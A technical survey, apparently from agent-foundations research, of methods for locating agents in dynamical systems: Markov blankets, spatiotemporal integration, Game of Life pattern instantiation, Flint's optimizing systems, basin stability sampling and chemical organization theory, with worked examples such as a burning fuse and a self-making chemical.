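In more recent work, the principle's proponents say that the inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises evolutionary fitness on average, which may be true but is little help in predicting what one animal will do next. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the critics found a real ambiguity, but argue that the critics misread how surprise and free energy are related, particularly at their minima.

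If a theorem by Dalton Sakthivadivel applies, almost every large system has at least an approximate blanket. The theorem uses a "blanket index", which is zero for a perfect blanket, and shows that the index tends to zero as the number of variables grows. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) relies on this theorem to answer Vicente Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems, such as candle flames, have no blanket and so fall outside the principle.

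This keeps the principle general but stops it from being useful for detecting agents, because if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does not distinguish an agent from anything else. In the Game of Life, for example, the state of one cell at one step depends on nine cells at the step before (itself and its eight neighbours) and affects nine cells at the step after. Those nine also depend on 24 other cells at the present step. Together these 42 cells form a blanket, so every cell has one, whether it belongs to a glider or to empty space.

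In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, and argue that the literature conflates the two. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are the same mathematical object in different settings, much as the number 1 has different neighbours among the whole numbers and among the real numbers. He also defends treating all such boundaries as useful fictions, which scientists can compare by how well they fit the data. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between the two readings.

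Ramstead's position is coherent, but on this view finding a blanket would show only that dividing the system there makes for a good model. Whether the division matters to the thing inside would remain open. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, thinks this leaves out the main point. Pendulums and people both stay stable under disturbance, so a theory built on stability does not distinguish a regulating mechanism from a system that produces itself.

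### Blankets that move

Most of this debate concerned a fixed set of blanket variables in a steady state. Both restrictions are awkward when searching for agents. A fixed set of variables poorly suits flames and gliders, which move, and organisms, which exchange matter with their surroundings. If a pattern eventually dies, the system reaches its true steady state only after the pattern is gone.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) drops both. It applies the independence condition to whole histories, so that the full path of the blanket variables separates the external path from the internal one. This solves the problem in the four-variable example, which came from past values of s and a (assuming that e and i also started out independent). It works there because s responds directly to e and not i, and a to i and not e. The paper's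 general equation lets a single blanket variable respond to both sides, and then the separation can fail. If db/dt = e + i + noise, the path of b roughly reveals the sum of e and i, so anyone who also learns e can estimate i.

They concede that Markov blankets are far too common to identify objects, so they add a second criterion, simplicity. Their algorithm looks for the division that gives the most compact account of how the whole system changes. It labels every small element at every moment as environment, boundary or interior. An element must be boundary before it can move from environment to interior. A small group of hidden variables summarises each region, and the environment's group cannot directly affect the interior's. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the summaries. They ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the best score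 for fit and simplicity.

One test used a burning fuse. The algorithm received the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 positions and 800 points in time, for 200 simulated flames. In the best solution, the interior is the zone that releases heat, the boundary is a strip in front of it and another behind, and the environment includes both burnt and unburnt fuse. When one flame went out, its label disappeared. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as treating the burnt stretch as the object, but these scored lower. The interior's variable followed the heat released and the environment's variable followed the flame's position, which is odd because the theory holds that the interior tracks the environment.

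Other tests show that the simplest description does not always pick out an individual. Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball swung in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. In the most common solution, the object is whichever balls are moving, so it jumps from one end to the other. In the next most common, the stationary balls are the boundary, and a moving ball counts as environment on one side and as object on the other. In Particle Lenia, where drifting particles assemble into something like a cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: a disordered state, an early and a later membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. These are stages in one cell's development, so an investigator who wanted to follow that cell would have to combine the five labels.

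The method needs measurements of every element over time, a limit on the number of objects, and a family of models to compare. In this version the hidden variables follow linear rules, so the algorithm treats any nonlinear effect as noise. The paper warns that the results are not reliable for prediction. It also claims no metaphysical significance for the labels, which are useful because they compress the data.

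### Patterns bound together across space and time

Even with moving labels, an investigator must decide whether the object at one step is the same individual as the object at the next. Biehl points out that many methods fail to settle this. When two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that finds structures separately at each time step cannot determine which glider, if either, survived.

His own proposal evaluates a pattern across space and time at once. A spatiotemporal pattern is a set of particular cells at particular times, each with a particular value. Divide the pattern into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the product of the parts' probabilities:

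log₂ [ p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

This number, the specific local integration, is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The complete local integration is the lowest specific local integration over every way of dividing the pattern. If it is positive, no division leaves the parts independent, and the pattern counts as an entity.

One of the thesis's test worlds contains two cells that never change and never interact. Suppose each is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. The pattern "cell A holds 1 now and 1 at the next step" has probability ½, and so does each half of it. The ratio of the pattern's probability to the product of its halves' probabilities is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, so the integration is 1 bit and the pattern is an entity. The pattern "cell A holds 1 and cell B holds 1" has probability ¼, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities.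 Its integration is zero, so the two cells count as separate things, as expected for cells that never interact.

This method needs a distribution of starting states, because integration depends on probabilities, and in a deterministic world they all come from that distribution. If cell A is certain to start at 1, the pattern and both its halves have probability 1, and the integration falls to zero. The same unchanging cell therefore counts as an entity under some starting distributions but not others. Similarly, whether a glider on a random grid counts as an entity could depend on the density of live cells.

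The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. A glider's five live cells over four steps make twenty elements, which can be divided in about 52 trillion ways, and that is for one candidate pattern. Biehl calls the calculation infeasible for large systems without major approximations. His definitions of perception and action are separate tests, applied after the entities have been found, and he leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. Beer derives the boundary more directly in the Game of Life, from the processes that regenerate the pattern, a criterion that belongs with the tests for self-maintenance.

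### Cutting out a pattern and pasting it elsewhere

The last approach depends on what the candidate would do somewhere else. In a deterministic world that contains no block, what a glider would do next to a block is defined only if there is a way to construct another world containing the same glider.

Instantiation is such an operation for the Game of Life. It takes three grids: a pattern p that contains the candidate, a context c that contains the new surroundings, and a mask m that says which cells to copy from p. The result is

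new grid at a cell = p at that cell if m is true there, and c at that cell otherwise.

The system then evolves under its ordinary rule. The candidate and the context are the same kind of object, so either could be treated as the agent. The context can also contain things that will disturb the candidate later, such as another glider on a collision course.

The investigator chooses the mask, which serves as the boundary between agent and environment. A natural default is to copy every live cell of the candidate and every cell that touches one. For a glider, this gives 22 cells, 5 live and 17 dead, at every stage of its cycle. Without the dead cells, a live cell in the context could touch the glider at the moment of insertion, and the experimenter would be testing the effects of that accidental contact along with the glider.

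A margin of one cell protects the glider only partly. The five live cells survive or die as they would in isolation, because all their neighbours come from the copy. But new cells can be born in the margin, where cells have neighbours outside the mask. For example, if the glider has its full row of three at the bottom, the context could contain a live cell two rows below the middle of that row, just outside the mask. In isolation, a cell would be born directly below the middle of the row. The extra live cell prevents that birth and causes two others, so the next grid holds six live cells that do not form a glider.

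The mask also applies only at the moment of insertion. It can't locate the candidate once the candidate has moved or touched something, so determining whether the original survived requires another method. Cutting and pasting also works less well in systems other than Life. Any combination of live and dead cells is a valid state of Life, but a patch of continuous Lenia pasted into new surroundings may have a sharp edge that the rule would never have produced, and the edge is itself a disturbance.

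### One flame, several boundaries

A flame that travels from left to right along a fuse brings out the differences. Ash lies behind it and fresh fuel ahead.

| Method | What the investigator supplies | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated coupling | The division itself | Wherever the investigator puts it |
| Fixed blanket | The wiring, or steady-state statistics | Round any stretch of fuse, burning or not |
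| Moving blanket | Measurements over time and a family of models | Round the zone that releases heat |
| Integration | Probabilities of starting states | In several places, one inside another |
| Cutting and pasting | A mask and a set of contexts | Round any patch that burns on in the same way elsewhere |

Beck and Ramstead draw two different boundaries for the flame's moving blanket. In their mathematical derivation, the boundary is the single point that separates burnt fuse from unburnt. When the algorithm fits the simulated data, it finds two edges and puts the ash outside the rear one.

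In a toy model of a fuse, the flame is equally likely to be at any of 64 sites and moves one site to the right at each step. Everything to its left is ash. The pattern "flame at site 33, then flame at site 34" has an integration of 6 bits, because each half has probability 1/64 and so does the whole. Now add "ash at site 32" at the first step. A flame at site 33 guarantees that ash, which has probability ½ on its own, so the larger pattern is still an entity, with an integration of 1 bit. Adding ash at site 1 instead gives about 0.02 bits. The flame is much more tightly bound to its own next position than to the ash, but a criterion that requires only positive integration counts all three patterns as entities, so it doesn't set a boundary between the flame and the ash.

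If an investigator cuts out only the hot zone and pastes it into the middle of a fresh fuse, the zone has fuel on both sides. If it is hot enough to light that fuel, two flames travel in opposite directions. To produce a single flame that travels right, the patch must also include enough ash on its left side for the heat to fade before it reaches the fuel there.

Where the boundary is drawn affects what an experiment on the flame measures. If the boundary follows the hot zone, replacing the ash with fresh fuel changes only the surroundings, and the flame responds by splitting in two. If the boundary includes the ash, the same experiment removes part of the candidate agent.

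## Measuring attractors, basins and robustness

After drawing a boundary around a candidate agent, an investigator can disturb it and see how reliably it recovers. Work in agent foundations usually starts from Flint's definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization*. Such a system tends to move towards a set of target configurations from any start in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same targets despite perturbations. The system includes everything involved in this process, so for a house under construction it includes the building crew, who will rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down.

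| System | Where it can start | Target | Flint's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Anywhere in the valley | The bottom | Yes, weakly |
| Crew with materials | Any arrangement with a working crew and usable materials | The house in the blueprint | Yes |
| Tree in fertile soil | Any state with a living seed or tree | A full-grown tree | Yes |
| Satellite in orbit | The intended orbit | The same orbit | No, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit |
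| Capped bottle of water | All the water inside | All the water inside | No, because the target is as large as the basin |

Robustness, one of Flint's three measures of optimizing systems, is the number of directions in which a system can be disturbed, and how far, before it stops moving toward its target. For example, a robot helping a ball to the bottom of a valley can get it past a barrier that would stop the ball alone. But the robot also adds weak points, since one flipped bit in its memory might disable it.

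A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory is enough to make it move the ball somewhere else, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would take new genes in every cell. Duality is how far a system can be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object being optimized. The robot and ball divide cleanly this way, but a tree does not, and Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of a tree is the optimizer.

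The essay's first example shows why basins need measuring. A program finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², replacing its estimate x at every step with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

If somebody overwrites x mid-run with a positive number up to about 15.9, the program still arrives at √2. If the new value is −1, it settles on −√2. Between 15.9 and 22.4, the estimate changes sign at least once and may end at either root. Above about 22.4, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate grows until the computer can no longer store it. Flint says the program would reach √2 from any new value. Its basin is much smaller than that, but it is still an optimizing system.

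### Disputes over the definition

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of the essay, called the clause about perturbations redundant. A perturbation that leaves the system in the basin cannot stop it from reaching the target, because every state in the basin leads there. (Kosoy also argues that agency requires learning, which this definition leaves out.)

An investigator has to measure both a system's basin and how quickly the system returns to its attractor, because the basin alone does not show whether it will survive repeated perturbations. For example, a chemical in a tank might have a steady concentration of 3 and a basin that extends down to 1. It survives the loss of half its molecules, because 1.5 is still in the basin. If it loses half once every unit of time, it recovers enough between losses to survive indefinitely. If it loses half every 0.8 units, each recovery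 falls a little short of the last, and eventually a loss takes the concentration below 1.

Target size is a harder problem because the definition requires a small target but doesn't specify how small. One reader of the essay observed that a real satellite slowly loses height to drag and ends up as wreckage on the ground. If the target is "wreckage on the ground", the satellite is as good an optimizing system as the ball. A metal bar whose temperature evens out also qualifies, and so does a galaxy falling into a black hole, as Flint accepted in the discussion.

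Flint suggested there that the degree of optimization could depend on the size of the target relative to the basin. For the tank this ratio depends on the investigator's tolerance, because the target is a single point and the investigator has to accept some range around it. If starts in the basin run from 1 to 5 and anything within 0.1 of 3 counts as a hit, the basin is 20 times as wide as the target, or 4.3 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01 it is 200 times as wide, or 7.6 bits. Waiting longer also raises the score, because displacements near 3 shrink by a factor of e⁶ per unit of time, so each extra unit allows a smaller target and adds 8.7 bits. Without noise the score has no upper limit. Random fluctuations in a real tank would set a natural tolerance, and they are probably the best basis for choosing one.

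John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that some optimization takes no visible time. For example, a program can find the minimum of a function by solving an equation once, without improving an estimate step by step. One reply was that the memory cell for the answer could have held any number beforehand and holds the right one afterwards, which is a large basin and a small target. But Wentworth pointed out that this is true of any program with a fixed output, including one that only prints zero. Flint's perturbations do separate the one-shot solver from an iterative one, because nothing corrects the one-shot solver's answer if somebody overwrites it. The one-shot solver fails this test even though it solves the same problem, so Flint's definition covers one way of reaching good outcomes and excludes others that people would also call optimization.

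### Finding the attractors

Factorising the tank's equation gave its fixed points directly. Most systems are too complicated for that, and sometimes an investigator has recorded trajectories but no equation. *Data-Driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning* (Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for identifying attractors from trajectories alone.

They start trajectories at points spread over a region of the state space and check when the trajectories have settled. A trajectory on a cycle never stops moving, so they compare the whole cloud of positions at one time with the cloud a step later. If the two clouds nearly coincide, the trajectories are probably close to their attractors. They then use an algorithm to group the final positions into clusters, treat each cluster as an attractor, and label each starting point with the cluster its trajectory reached.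 Finally, they train a small neural network to predict the label from the starting point, so that they can estimate the basins where no trajectory began.

One test system circles the origin at a distance r that obeys

dr/dt = −r(r − 1)(r − 2)(r − 3).

The system has attracting cycles at distances 1 and 3, with an unstable cycle between them at 2. The clouds stopped changing after about six steps, and the clusters matched the two attracting cycles. The researchers then trained 100 small networks, and 31 of them gave basins with the right overall shape. Those 31 included every network with a low enough error on test data, so an investigator who does not know the answer can train many networks and trust the result that the best ones agree on. The method missed the unstable fixed point at the origin, where no trajectory ends.

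Small basins are easy to miss. In a three-dimensional system with four attractors, one attractor's basin contained fewer than 4% of the starting points, and Gameiro and colleagues warn that a network can reach a low error while missing such a basin entirely. Even without a network, an investigator needs 74 random starting points for a 95% chance of landing at least once in a basin that fills 4% of the sampled region, and about three million if the basin fills one millionth of it.

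This rules out uniform sampling as a way of discovering organisms. Flint's tree grows in a sealed region, and almost every arrangement of the atoms in that region is just gas, so the investigator has to start with a tree and damage it.

### Estimating the basin's share

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring an attractor's stability by the size of its basin. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, state the definition in terms of a probability distribution μ, which describes where a disturbance is likely to put the system. The basin stability of an attractor A is

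S(A) = μ(B(A)),

the probability that a disturbed system returns to A. To estimate it, the investigator draws N starting states from μ, runs each until its destination is clear, and counts the number M that reach A. The estimate is M/N, with a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/N).

In the tank example, suppose starting points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. Every starting point above 1 leads to 3, so the true share that leads to 3 is 0.8. With 1,000 starting points, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 0.013, and most estimates will fall between 0.775 and 0.825. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 160,000 starting points.

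The investigator also needs a rule for when to stop a run. A concentration between 2 and 4 stays in that range and always goes on to 3, so a run can stop as soon as it enters the range. A start at 1.01 takes 2.2 units of time to reach 2. If the investigator allows only one unit, about 2% of all runs end between 1 and 2. Counting these as failures would put the share of successful runs at about 0.78, an error nearly twice the standard error. Drawing more starts would not reduce this error.

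The share can differ greatly from the standard measure of stability, which is how fast small displacements die away. Menck and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of the Amazon, where trees return water to the air and so help to keep the forest wet enough to grow. If C is the fraction of land under forest, r the growth rate and m the death rate,

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − mC if C is above a threshold, and −mC if it is below.

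Let r = 1 and m = 0.2. The forest has a stable state at C = 0.8, and small displacements decay at a rate of 0.8. A drier climate raises the threshold but changes neither the stable state nor the decay rate. If starting values of C are uniform between 0 and 1, the fraction that leads to forest is 1 minus the threshold, which falls from 0.8 when the threshold is 0.2 to 0.3 when the threshold is 0.7. Someone who measured only how fast the forest recovers from small losses would see no change until the threshold passed 0.8 and the forest state ceased to exist.

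The standard error does not depend on the number of variables, so sampling works even in large systems. Menck and colleagues used it on networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, with 300 variables in total, and took 500 starting states for each estimate. They measured the basin of the state in which all the oscillators move together. As they rewired more of the links at random, the linear measure of stability improved, but the share of starting states in the basin fell.

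A basin's share of the state space can be tiny just because the system has many variables. If a box-shaped basin covers 90% of the range of each of 300 variables, its share is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about two in a hundred trillion. Its attractor might still survive every likely disturbance, because few real disturbances change all 300 variables at once.

Basin sizes can be estimated reliably even when the boundaries between basins are complicated. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with four main attractors whose basins interleave at every scale. When they reduced the numerical precision, some starting points led to a different attractor. The share of the 1,000 starting points that reached each attractor hardly changed, presumably because switches in different directions roughly cancelled.

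Sampling failed in a second system, where every neighbourhood of a point in one basin contains a substantial part of another. The estimates varied by up to 50% depending on the numerical precision, and were reliable only for starting points close to the attractor. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision. If the two estimates differ by less than the standard error, rounding is not a serious problem.

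### Choosing the disturbances

The tank's equation fixes the basin, but the share also depends on the distribution of starts.

| How the tank gets its new concentration | Share that returns to 3 |
|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Uniform between 0 and 5 | 0.80 |
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | 0.99 |
| Exponential distribution with mean 1 | 0.37 |
| From 3, lose a uniformly random fraction | 0.67 |
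| From 3, gain any amount | 1.00 |

None of these figures is the tank's true robustness. An investigator who reported 0.99 would have calculated correctly, but mostly from huge additions of chemical, which the tank always survives. To compare two candidates, the investigator should expose both to the same disturbances, then check whether changing the distribution of disturbances reverses which one is more robust. Menck and colleagues checked their oscillators in a similar way by drawing starting states from a different region, and the pattern stayed the same.

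Varying the kind of disturbance also shows where a system is weak. *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015) describes a version of basin stability that disturbs one oscillator in a network and starts the rest in their synchronised state. Repeating this for each oscillator gives the share of its disturbances from which the network recovers, and so shows which oscillators most often destroy the synchrony when disturbed. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) extends the method to disturbances of several oscillators at once. These measurements come close to what Flint's robustness requires, since they record which directions are safe as well as how many.

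The same approach gives the tree a sensible score, with a share close to 1 if the distribution covers lost leaves, cut branches and moved soil. The distribution then contains much of the information about what a tree normally encounters, and an investigator who finds an unfamiliar pattern in an unfamiliar world will have to guess the distribution.

### Blocks, gliders and eaters

A group of agent-foundations researchers defined robustness and retargetability exactly for the Game of Life. They use instantiation, which pastes a pattern into different contexts, rather than disturbing the pattern directly. Pasting a pattern p into a context c produces the grid c(p). The pattern is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, c(p) eventually reaches a state in P. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true.

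Their example of an optimizing system is the eater, a motionless pattern that can absorb gliders. When a glider hits it from the right direction, the collision destroys the glider and deforms the eater, which regains its shape a few steps later. The contexts are grids with gliders approaching on suitable paths, and the target is a grid with only the eater on it. The researchers compared the eater to the ball in the valley, the block (a motionless square of four live cells) to the bottle cap, and the glider to the satellite. They did not class the block or the glider as an optimizing system.

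Single-cell changes give a rough measure of the block's basin. The block and the cells that touch it make 16 cells in all.

| Change to the block | Number of cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one of its live cells | 4 | The block is whole again after one step |
| Add a live cell that touches only a corner | 4 | A different motionless pattern with five cells |
| Add a live cell along a side | 8 | An empty grid after four steps |

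The block therefore recovers from a quarter of these changes. By contrast, killing any one of the five live cells in the glider's step-0 shape destroys the glider. Depending on which cell is killed, what remains is a block, another motionless pattern, four blinking lines or nothing.

A glider on an empty grid therefore persists, but it is not an attractor in the sense of repairing damage or returning to its old path after a deflection. Searching only for patterns that last would turn up gliders and blocks, but would give no reason to think either is robust.

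In a world like Life, counting how many altered grids return to a pattern is more useful than applying the mathematical definition of an attractor. The states of a finite grid are separate points, so a neighbourhood of a cycle can consist of the cycle alone. Every cycle then counts as an attractor, even if no altered grid returns to it.

The researchers first gave the empty board as another example of an optimizing system, because it recovers when somebody adds a few live cells too far apart to survive. They withdrew the example when they realised that every finite pattern would pass the same test. For example, lone cells added far from a glider vanish in one step without affecting the glider.

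One commenter accepted the result and treated the glider and the distant cells as two independent optimizing systems. That is consistent, but it credits the glider with an effect it didn't cause. A simple check is to run the same context without the candidate. The lone cells would vanish even without the glider, whereas a glider heading for an eater would fly on if the eater were removed.

The definitions also leave the problem of target size unsolved. If the target includes every grid that could result from inserting a pattern, the pattern is robust in all contexts because it reaches the target at step zero. The researchers suggest measuring a target by its number of states, the number of live cells in those states or the length of its shortest description, but do not settle on one.

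Retargetability builds on robustness. A pattern p is retargetable for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, some pattern that differs only slightly from p is robust for that goal. The same set of contexts must be used for every goal. One example is a glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders. Rotating the gun sends the gliders into a different quarter of the grid. The rotation is a small change if measured by the length of its description, but a large one if measured by the number of cells it moves.

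Another of their examples is a computer built inside Life, which calculates something different when its input changes. This example also shows why robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change in input gives the computer a new goal, any context that happens to cause that change will divert the computer from its old goal.

### Scoring the improbability of the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a measure of optimization that does not mention basins. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts with a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure of how common each would be without optimization. The score is

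−log₂(probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred).

If the second best of eight equally likely outcomes occurs, two of the eight are at least as good, so the score is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Like Flint's ratio, this measures how small a target the system hit. But it involves no disturbance, so a single lucky result can score as highly as a reliable one.

The score depends heavily on what "without optimization" means. Suppose that concentrations closer to 3 rank higher, and that the tank ends up exactly 0.1 away. The obvious defaults give very different answers:

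- If the default is a concentration picked uniformly between 0 and 5, the probability of doing at least as well is 0.04 and the score is 4.6 bits.
- If the default is to let the tank run for a long time from such a start, the probability is 0.8 and the score is 0.3 bits.
- If the default is to let it run with production switched off, the concentration always falls towards 0. The probability tends to zero, and the score grows without limit.

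This dependence was the main point of dispute in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several scores of this kind. One commenter objected that a system should not become less of an optimizer because somebody has learned how it works. The reply was that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer believes. That answer is reasonable when the optimizer is a separate object that an experimenter can remove. In the tank, removing production leaves a different system than removing the whole reaction does, and choosing between them means deciding where the optimizer is, so the score works best after the investigator has already found the agent.

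Yudkowsky also considers the problem of choosing the ranking after the fact. After seeing thirty coin flips, an observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and give it a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore subtracts the number of bits needed to describe what the mind wants. Describing the sequence takes about 30 bits, so the score drops to about zero. The same correction would discourage Flint's readers from inventing elaborate targets to fit whatever a system happened to do, although a short target such as "everything at the same temperature" would still pass.

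A ranking omits how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include this by using numerical utilities, but ends without a satisfactory measure. One version of the score changes if somebody adds a terrible outcome to the list, even if that outcome never happens. In another, doubling all the utilities doubles the score, although the doubled numbers represent the same preferences.

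*Defining optimization*, a page by the agent-foundations research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition of optimization is generally accepted. It notes that most attempts would count any trajectory in a basin of attraction as optimization, even in very simple systems where nobody would find it impressive. Dovetail accepts this consequence and regards attractors as optimizers, though mostly boring ones, and agents as a more interesting class within them.

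If we accept it, we still need a test for the harder task of picking out the agents. The measurements described so far cannot provide that test, because they give identical results for the self-making chemical and the ball on the two-dip track, which obey the same equation.

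## Checking whether the pattern maintains itself

The self-making chemical and the ball on the two-dip track obey the same equation, so an investigator can tell them apart only by interfering with the processes behind it. The simplest way is a removal test, in which the investigator stops one process, leaves the others running, and checks whether the state survives. When production stops, the tank loses its attractor at 3. The ball has no production to stop, and it stays where it is even if the track is levelled.

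### Stopping the process and removing the pattern

The terms of an equation don't always correspond to separate processes. The ball in the single bowl obeys dy/dt = 3 − y, which has the same form as an equation for a constant supply of 3 and a loss proportional to y. For the ball, both terms describe one force, the pull of the slope, and the 3 is the position of the bottom of the bowl. Deleting the 3 would send the ball to 0 because it would move the bottom of the bowl there.

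A tank can obey the same equation with two real processes behind it. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, analyse a chemical a that flows in at a constant rate k₁ and breaks down at a rate k₂ per molecule:

da/dt = k₁ − k₂a.

The concentration settles at k₁/k₂, which is 3 if k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1. Shutting off the inflow makes the concentration fall to 0, so this tank passes the removal test. But the chemical does nothing to maintain itself, because the inflow would continue with or without it.

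To tell the two tanks apart, the investigator does a second removal, taking away the pattern and leaving everything else in place. If the investigator empties the tank with the steady inflow, the concentration is back within 5% of 3 after three units of time. The self-making tank stays empty after the same treatment, because production requires molecules that are already there. Self-maintenance requires the state and the process to depend on each other.

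Reducing a process gradually shows how much of it the state needs. If production in the self-making tank is kx² instead of 4x², the tank has a nonzero steady state only if k is at least 2√3, or about 3.46. As k falls from 4 to that value, the stable concentration falls from 3 to about 1.73. Cutting production by 14% therefore destroys the state, just as stopping production does, but more slowly.

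*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* describes a similar experiment on growing neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells whose update rule is a small neural network trained to grow a shape. The finished shape keeps changing slightly. When the experimenters suppressed these small updates, the shape recovered less well from damage, and they interpreted this as a sign of self-maintenance. This is weaker evidence than a removal test would give, because a shape that repairs itself badly might still last indefinitely if nothing damaged it.

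### Which sets of chemicals can replace themselves

Removing processes one at a time would be slow in a network of many chemicals. Chemical organization theory offers a quicker check that needs only the list of reactions. Let X be a set of chemical species, and let R(X) be the set of reactions whose reactants all belong to X. An inflow has no reactants, so it belongs to R(X) for every X.

X is closed if the reactions in R(X) produce only members of X. For example, the set {a, b} is not closed if a and b react to form c.

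The definition of a self-maintaining set uses the stoichiometric matrix S. It has a row for each species and a column for each reaction, and each entry is the number of molecules the reaction produces minus the number it consumes. If the vector v lists how often each reaction happens, then Sv gives the net change in every species. X is self-maintaining if there is some v such that

- vᵢ > 0 for every reaction i in R(X), and vᵢ = 0 for every other reaction;
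- (Sv)ⱼ ≥ 0 for every species j in X.

So all the reactions must be able to run without any member of X declining. Busseniers and colleagues use the reactions 2a → b and b → a to show that a set can produce everything it consumes and still run down. Each species produces the other, but two molecules of a go into each b and only one comes back. To keep a from declining, the second reaction has to happen at least twice as often as the first, but to keep b from declining, it can happen no more often than the first.

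A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an organization. Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio, who developed the theory, proved that the species present at any steady state form an organization, assuming that a reaction runs exactly when all its reactants are present. The set is closed because if a reaction produced an absent species, that species would start to accumulate and the state would not be steady. It is self-maintaining because the steady-state reaction rates are all positive within the set and produce no net change, so they are a suitable v.

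Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, reports that later work extends the theorem to most other stable behaviour, including cycles. Veloz counts a species as present only if its concentration exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be lower than every nonzero steady concentration, or the set of present species could omit a scarce product and fail to be closed.

### A network that passes and still dies

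The converse of the theorem is false, as a network of four reactions shows. Chemical a flows in, b converts a into more b, and both decay:

| | Inflow of a | a + b → 2b | Decay of a | Decay of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in b | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The set {a, b} is closed. It is also self-maintaining, because v = (2, 1, 1, 1) leaves the amounts of both species unchanged. The set {a} is an organization too, with inflow balancing decay. The set {b} and the empty set are not closed, because the inflow adds a to both.

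Whether b survives depends on the rates. Let the inflow be φ, and let every other rate constant be 1:

da/dt = φ − a − ab, db/dt = ab − b = (a − 1)b.

The concentration of b rises only while a is above 1. With an inflow of 0.5, a settles at 0.5 even without b to consume it, so b dies out from any starting amount. With an inflow of 2, b multiplies until it has brought a down to 1, and b also settles at 1. This state is stable because both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1.

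The algebraic test misses this because it lets the investigator choose the reaction rates freely, whereas in a real tank the concentrations determine all the rates together. For an inflow of 0.5, the rates v = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) balance. But decay rates of 0.25 mean that both concentrations are 0.25, and at those concentrations a + b → 2b runs at a rate of 0.0625, a quarter of what the balance requires.

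The test is therefore necessary for a steady state but not sufficient. Busseniers and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not show whether an organization will reach a fixed point or survive a small disturbance. In one of their examples, a catalyst c helps a to copy itself:

da/dt = (k₁c − k₂)a.

The set {a, c} is an organization, but a dies out if c is below k₂/k₁, grows without limit if c is above it, and stays at its starting level if the two are equal. None of these cases has an attractor in which a survives.

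They also conjecture that a closed, self-maintaining set of species that influence one another will generally remain so when concentrations or rates change. The network with a and b looks like a counterexample, because each species affects the other and lowering the inflow from 2 to 0.5 eliminates b.

Even with an inflow of 2, the last few molecules of b could all decay by chance before any made a copy, and a cannot produce b unless some b is present. *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems* describes a self-organized system as vulnerable if its own processes can take it to a "sink", a state in which it has lost the ability to organize itself. It defines a seed as a minimal collection of components from which the rest can regenerate. One molecule of b is a seed here, because the inflow supplies a. The self-making chemical needs a seed of two molecules, because production starts with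 a pair.

Applying the theory to the earlier examples provides information that the equation of motion leaves out. The self-making chemical forms an organization, whereas the ball on the two-dip track has no reactions to test. But the theory does not distinguish the stable concentration of 3 from the unstable one of 1, because the same species is present at both. It also accepts {a} in the network above as an organization, even though an outside supply maintains it. The two removal tests still help identify which members of an organization help maintain it. At an inflow of 2, b passes both tests, but a fails the second because the inflow replaces it.

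### Goals as whatever persists

Busseniers and colleagues want to explain how goals could arise in chemistry without a designer. They adopt Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what it does. They define a goal as something that stays the same while disturbances and the system's reactions to them vary. It could be a final state, a ratio, a pattern of reaction rates or the continued presence of certain species.

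The two reactions a → b and b → a, with rate constants k₁ and k₂, show that what counts as a system's goal depends on which disturbances the investigator considers. Adding more a changes the final amounts, but the ratio b/a returns to k₁/k₂. Changing k₁ changes the ratio, but the total a + b stays the same. After either disturbance, the two reactions end up running at equal rates.

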